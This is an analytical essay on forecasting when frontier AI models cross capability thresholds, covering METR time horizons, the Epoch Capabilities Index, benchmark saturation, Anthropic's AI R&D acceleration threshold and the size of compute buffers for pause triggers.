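The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the tasks. It then gives each model suitable tools, runs it six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

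METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^α)**

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and α sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Suppose h is two hours and α is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports the horizon at 80% success, which in this example is a quarter of the usual one.

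A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

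### A shrinking doubling time

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They also suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had only a few models as evidence.

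*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its measurements in early 2026 using a larger set of tasks, and found a doubling time of roughly four months for models released since 2024. Its November 2026 estimate is about 3.6 months.

These differences are large when extended over a year or two. METR regarded horizons above 16 hours as unreliable until it added longer tasks, and forecasters often use a working month, 167 hours, as a milestone for AI that can carry out substantial projects. Getting from one to the other takes 3.4 doublings:

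| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025) | 3.3-fold | 24 months |
| 4 months (early 2026) | 8-fold | 14 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10-fold | 12 months |

Suppose a developer set its capability threshold at 167 hours and its pause trigger at 16 hours. If it relied on the first paper's rate, it would expect two years of lead time but have only one year.

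The lead time could be shorter still if progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the lead time would shrink only slightly, from 12 months to just under 11. If the pace suddenly doubled, it would shrink to six months. This is a real possibility, since *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as it used to.

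The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a consistent error as large as the differences between the people METR tested. That is 1.2 doublings, which would change the date when a given horizon is reached by about four months at the newest rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR's strongest professionals tended to attempt the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. METR hasn't published the data needed to check this.

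The trend also predicted progress better than some arguments that it would break. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling reasons to think that much larger reinforcement learning runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

Cautious forecasts did less well in early 2026, when measured capability grew faster than the long-run trend. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the trend might have sped up, Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That gain would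 have taken nine months at the old rate, but the two models came out two and a half months apart.

But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the newest rate. The model might have been hardly better than its predecessor or already far beyond Cotra's forecast for December. A developer with the 16-hour trigger could not have told from this measurement whether the model had reached it.

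### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly software work. The ECI covers more ground by combining about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a simple average would depend on which tests each model happened to take. Epoch AI instead assumes that a score depends on the distance between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

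**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once, adjusting for tests on which guessing earns points. Two models with no test in common can be compared through other models that share tests with both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

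Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier ECI trend from April 2024 would have expected models to take two years to make the progress they made in about 13 months.

Fitting a bend to past data is easy, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested whether including one would have improved forecasts. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data series and compared their forecasts with later results, mainly over the following six months. The series were the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of maths tests and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code.

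On all of these measures except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster progress, but within a few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to reason at length and spent more computation on each answer. The timing alone can't show which of these changes sped up progress. This matters for forecasts because a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning should stop adding speed once it takes up a large share of the computing budget. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

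A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no sign of acceleration. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. The measures that did accelerate are weighted towards programming and maths, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so dangerous abilities that are hard to check may not have sped up as much.

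The latest scores are somewhat above trend. In November 2026 Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, and soon afterwards found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In September Epoch had estimated the recent trend at about 14 points a year, while Ivanov used 16.6. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, those rates would give scores of about 168 and 171 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 reached 174 between two and six months early.

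That is a modest error for a fifteen-month forecast, and part of it may be noise. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model of late 2025, was almost seven points wide, equal to about six months of progress at the slower rate. With this much uncertainty, the index can show that progress has roughly followed the trend, but detecting a change in the trend takes scores from several models.

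### How long a new benchmark lasts

The warning from a single benchmark lasts from when models first solve some of its problems until they solve nearly all of them. This period has become short even for tests that experts designed to be very hard.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of research-level maths problems run by Epoch. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

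ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to it. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so scores on that setup could still rise. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is an elicitation gap about as large as the one Pimpale and colleagues found on software faults.

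The formula behind the ECI allows a rough estimate of when models passed 50% on a benchmark. If capability (C) rises steadily, a score climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. On such a curve, models would have gone from 5% to 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in about six months, and from 1% to 50% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 in about the same time. A developer that tested every three months and needed another three to respond would have used up all six months.

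These two benchmarks may not be typical. Researchers design tests to be just beyond current models, and a test that models master quickly attracts more attention than one that stays out of reach. The warning also depends on the test existing, so nobody could have seen the first 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before March 2026, even if models were already capable of it.

### Does the trend depend on the scale?

A forecaster who says that progress was steady, or that it jumped, has to assume that equal distances on a scale represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. Benchmarks can similarly rank models without showing how far apart they are in ability.

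The ECI has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, and Lewis thinks these are essentially the same trend on different scales. On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the suite it solves, so a steady rise in the score produces exponential growth in the time horizon. If time horizons measured ability directly, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

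Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from how long people take to do tasks. The time someone needs for a task grows by a constant factor with each step in difficulty, and a more capable person needs a constant fraction of that time. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. A task therefore has no fixed length, and the horizon depends on whose completion times are used.

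The gaps between models' ECI scores depend on the formula used to calculate them. On any one benchmark, a rise from 20% to 50% counts as the same gain as one from 50% to 80%, or from 80% to 94%. Other formulas fit the data about as well and would space the models differently, though Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture. He is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models.

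This could account for the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. METR's suite has a similar shift between kinds of task. Its easiest quarter consists of very short software actions, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move on to longer tasks with many steps. WeirdML has no such shift and shows no acceleration. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, because real acceleration would fit the same data and the formula is meant to correct for differences in discrimination.

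*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives separate evidence that METR's scale is uneven. It re-estimates the horizons of 26 models from their results on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness can't explain the fast doublings since GPT-5, because the best models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes by then.

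A pause trigger can still work despite much of this criticism. A horizon of 167 hours is the same threshold whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. But the forecast date depends on the scale, because extending a straight line gives a different date on each. Suppose the best horizon went from 4 hours to 16 in the past year. If it keeps growing fourfold a year, it reaches 167 hours in 20 months, but if it keeps gaining 12 hours a year, it takes more than 12 years. Past data can help to choose between them, and METR's comparison of curves strongly favours the first. Epoch's test on later results is useful in the same way, because allowing for the 2024 bend improved predictions on those scales, even if the bend came partly from the benchmarks.

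Lewis's argument is a stronger objection to the safety buffer. Ten ECI points might represent a small increase in danger between 150 and 160 but a large one between 170 and 180, so a buffer of fixed size would not give the same protection at every level. He recommends arguing about specific risks with specific evidence, which for hacking could include security incidents, insurance premiums, newly found software flaws and hacking test results.

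### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original trend took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model solves almost every task, its result depends on a few long ones, and many of those have estimated rather than measured human times. The forecast from 16 to 167 hours therefore started at the limit of what the suite could reliably measure.

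In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and warned that measuring these capabilities is becoming harder. Timing one person on one 167-hour task would mean paying a professional for a month, and METR would need several people and many tasks to get a dependable curve. Once the tasks exist, evaluating a model takes METR at least one to two weeks.

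A developer can treat a saturated test as a trigger for a pause, in line with OpenAI's practice of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out. This protects against missing a crossing, but the pause may come long before the danger, because the test's hardest tasks determine the capability level that triggers it.

### What an average can hide

Progress is uneven across skills. One open-ended task in METR's update was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even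 the two with the highest ECI scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such gaps make the trends a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from ECI scores, with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the newest rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If the threshold is automating a company's research, a trigger based on METR's tasks could fire well over a year early.

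An average could understate other dangers. Suppose an index averaged 50 tests, one of them on hacking. If a new model scored 90% on that test, up from 10% for the previous model, and the other scores stayed the same, the index would rise by only 1.6 points, which would look like ordinary progress. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but it also reduces each model to one number.

Skills tend to improve together, as Ruan and colleagues found, which is why a single index can summarize them. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differ in length, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At the most recent growth rate, a skill whose horizon is ten times the general one reaches any given length a year before the general trend does. A developer would need a separate trend for each dangerous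 skill to know which are that far ahead.

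## Have developers and forecasters seen actual threshold crossings coming?

Only a few threshold crossings so far can be checked against a dated forecast or an earlier statement. Most came sooner than people expected. Experts were off by more than five years about a virology test. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, then declared that threshold met less than three months later. One milestone arrived on time, but it was a goal OpenAI had set for itself.

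### The virology test

The clearest miss was in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute worked on a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. They gave one estimate for the world as it was and others assuming that language models had gained particular abilities.

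The participants were well qualified. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute also invited superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the median respondent expected to happen after 2030. The researchers then measured such a team's score and found that models had already passed it.

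*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparisons. The forecast was off by more than five years, whether models overtook the team shortly before or shortly after the respondents answered.

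Part of the explanation may be that nobody had measured the human team's score when the respondents made their forecasts, so they had to guess both how fast models were improving and how far the models still had to go. A developer that defines a capability threshold by human performance has the same problem until it measures that performance.

Most of the experts thought that a condition they associated with a fivefold higher risk was years away, but it already held. They expected safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders to together bring the risk back down to 0.4%. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each activated stronger safeguards for a new model because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

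The Forecasting Research Institute was able to score a later forecast, about a randomised trial of how much language models help people with hands-on laboratory work. A group called Active Site told the institute about the trial in August 2025. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, so the models had probably helped less than the forecasters had assumed.

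Forecasters therefore seem to have erred in opposite directions on two measures of the same danger. They predicted that models would take much longer to match the virologists on a test than they actually took, and then overestimated how much the models would help in practice. A pause trigger based on the test would have fired years before the experts expected, and perhaps well before the models were much use to someone working in a laboratory.

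### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and did not release it to the public. The company tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Up to Opus 4.6, its leading models' scores had risen nearly linearly, by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, roughly five months ahead of the trend.

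Anthropic tried to measure the acceleration by fitting two lines that meet at a bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but that fit had only two months of progress after the bend. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of progress is a warning sign, so the same scores put the company either just below that threshold or far above it, depending on where the bend is placed.

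METR's time horizon estimates could not show whether Mythos Preview was a jump in capability. METR estimated that the model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and at one doubling every four months the trend would have reached 17 hours by April, so the estimate is compatible with no jump. But the interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at that rate, and METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

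Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic expected the jump. Its published analysis compares Mythos Preview with the earlier trend after the fact. The company attributed the gain to its human researchers' work but gave no details. METR later saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, so the company does make them, but the public can't compare them with the results.

One explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new tier above Opus. Moving to a larger model size gives a company a one-off gain, but its next model of the old size should still score near the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this pattern. It scored about 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars, according to Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities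 and risks).

Some people took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. But it had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7, even if staff had used it internally for a while before the announcement. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so its results could not show how fast the best models were improving.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with competitors in computing power. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and more revenue pays for more compute. The result could also be due to chance, since the case rested on one model and its announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model three months later, the model would have been only about 2.4 points above the line.

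Later models made chance and a one-off gain less likely explanations. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. But a developer deciding in April whether to pause would not have had those later models.

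### Anthropic's test for faster research

The AI research threshold has the best-documented history, because Anthropic, METR and outside researchers all published estimates as models approached it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating research.

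The second test requires overall ability to improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation, so that the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic can base its decision on an observed or expected doubling.

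Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain in all. Doubling that rate takes roughly an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) in one year. Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

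This last point makes researchers' productivity hard to use as a leading indicator. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an informal poll of its staff suggested that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain in productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely, but estimated that it would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

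Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, makes another estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra guesses that a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress takes about a tenfold gain in research labour. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's guess is higher because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

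By October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. Under Anthropic's earlier conversion, that was still far too little to double progress, but under Cotra's it was slightly more than enough. The polls were very rough, with staff voting by emoji on Slack. Even an exact figure would have given little warning, because the two conversions differed by a factor of four.

### From "not yet" to "met"

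In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and accepted the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but found Anthropic's support for it inadequate. The reviewers objected to how much Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey. They also said AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument. Nine months later, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold in this way.

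Another sign came in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, a personal view that others at METR disputed. The calculation assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. It also estimated researchers' productivity rather than the pace of progress, so it did not show that the threshold was close.

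Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the report's finding that automated research was accelerating and Anthropic's plan not to release an internal model that seemed stronger than Mythos. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

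*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

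METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, they crossed it almost four months before Anthropic announced a crossing.

Anthropic next warned the public in early November, when it wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that it had determined the threshold to be met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the new decision on the models it expected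 to build and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic therefore used a forecast to declare a crossing, as its policy allows. But the public had about a week's warning between "may imminently meet" and "met", and less than three months' warning from when it heard that the factor was below two. Anthropic's staff had more warning because they knew the private estimate in August. How much more depends on internal forecasts that the company has not published.

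Outside forecasters also expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their surprise surprised Mowshowitz, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing that METR found. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

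### How certain is the doubling?

The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

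Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public numbers behind this vary widely:

| METR's estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
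| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR wrote that a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, so the upper end of Greenblatt's prediction may have been right.

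Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, and that low baseline would make the later pace look more impressive. To prevent this, Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, but a slow company's fastest rate can still be low. The figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

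METR based its overall judgment on more than these scores, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and indicate where the redactions mattered, but acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

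Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Cotra went further than METR's team and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Given the range in the table, progress has more likely than not sped up a good deal, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the factor is above or below two. If a trigger depends on the exact factor, the developer's choice of how to estimate it could decide whether the trigger fires.

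### Is AI the cause?

A doubling counts under the policy only if much of it plausibly comes from AI. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. A researcher told METR that writing the code for a single idea could once take up to two days, so staff skipped many experiments that they now run.

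Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that those extra experiments also need computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that goes into training models, but research compute, which tests new ideas, is a separate matter. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Suppose AI has the effect of doubling the number of researchers. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which doubles the overall rate. Doubling the rate through labour alone would take the equivalent of about 3.5 times as many researchers.

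A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them. If Anthropic increased compute in proportion to researcher productivity, AI accounts for 55% of their joint effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. Tadepalli assumes that the price of extra compute stays the same however much the company uses. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI's share would be larger.

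The threshold was probably still crossed despite this objection, because 44% could still count as a substantial part, and Tadepalli says the company bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the objection would change forecasts for the next year. Anthropic knows its plans for research compute in advance, so the part of the acceleration that comes from compute is easier to predict, and that part would shrink if chips ran short.

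nostalgebraist proposes that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration and simply arrived late at Anthropic. OpenAI's pace had doubled in 2024 with its reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, a change visible in Epoch's public index without any internal data. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. If AI-assisted research had added a second doubling to the one from 2024, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, and they aren't.

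The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since a company that is catching up would speed up more than the industry. The timing is less convincing, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic's large-scale reinforcement learning came several months later. Two companies could also double their pace for different reasons, especially since coding agents were much weaker in 2024.

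If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant, and the threshold's second condition is not met because AI did not cause the doubling. Progress may instead keep speeding up as the models improve if METR is right. METR had evidence on the cause that outsiders lack, which is a reason to give its view more weight, although Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Scores would have risen steeply over the past year under either account, so the scores up to October don't show which is right.

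### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's case looks much more like a successful prediction. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had met the first goal.

OpenAI's goal was not an independent forecast, because the company chose the milestone, could direct staff and compute towards it, and decided what counted as an intern. Still, its leaders had to judge almost a year ahead what would be achievable, and they seem to have been about right. This suggests that a developer can usefully predict its own progress that far ahead, at least for an ability it is trying to build. It would be harder to predict when a dangerous ability that nobody is trying to build will arrive.

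In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success falls off with task length as in the simplest version of METR's curve, where α is 1, the time horizon doubled about one and a half times in those seven months, which is somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

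The agents' success rate in October also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. An outsider who had forecast an "intern" for September 2026 could have judged the forecast right or wrong depending on which figure they used.

OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is still more than a year away. Mowshowitz reports that Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Todd thinks Claude could plausibly be close to automating that research fully by the end of that year, a few months before OpenAI's date.

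## Are the buffers large enough?

A sixfold buffer, the size Anthropic chose in 2023, gives a developer time to halt a training run at most plausible rates of progress, as long as its tests reveal everything the model can do. Tests often miss capabilities, and post-training improvements alone have raised performance more than a sixfold increase in training compute would. A buffer large enough to allow for such gains would stop development more than a year before models became dangerous.

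### How long a buffer lasts

Anthropic uses ninefold growth in effective compute as its example of a normal year. At that rate, effective compute takes 7.6 months to grow fourfold (log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years) and 9.8 months to grow sixfold. If growth were twice as fast, at ninefold every six months or 81-fold a year, it would take 3.8 and 4.9 months.

Anthropic picked those numbers as an example, and estimates from data vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with the threefold figure Epoch AI had used before. Epoch also estimated in 2024 that the compute behind frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying that by the sixfold efficiency gain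 gives combined growth of about 27-fold a year.

That may be too high. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress to algorithms. If a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms is that share of the total on a logarithmic scale, effective compute grows between nine- and twentyfold a year. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest a much lower rate, with a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, but they measured only pretraining.

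| Assumption | Growth in a year | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's efficiency gains, compute tripling | 5.6-fold | 9.6 months | 12.4 months |
| Anthropic's illustration | 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Ho and colleagues' efficiency gains, compute growing 4.5-fold | 27-fold | 5.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Anthropic's illustration at double the pace | 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
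| The 27-fold rate at double the pace | 729-fold | 2.5 months | 3.3 months |

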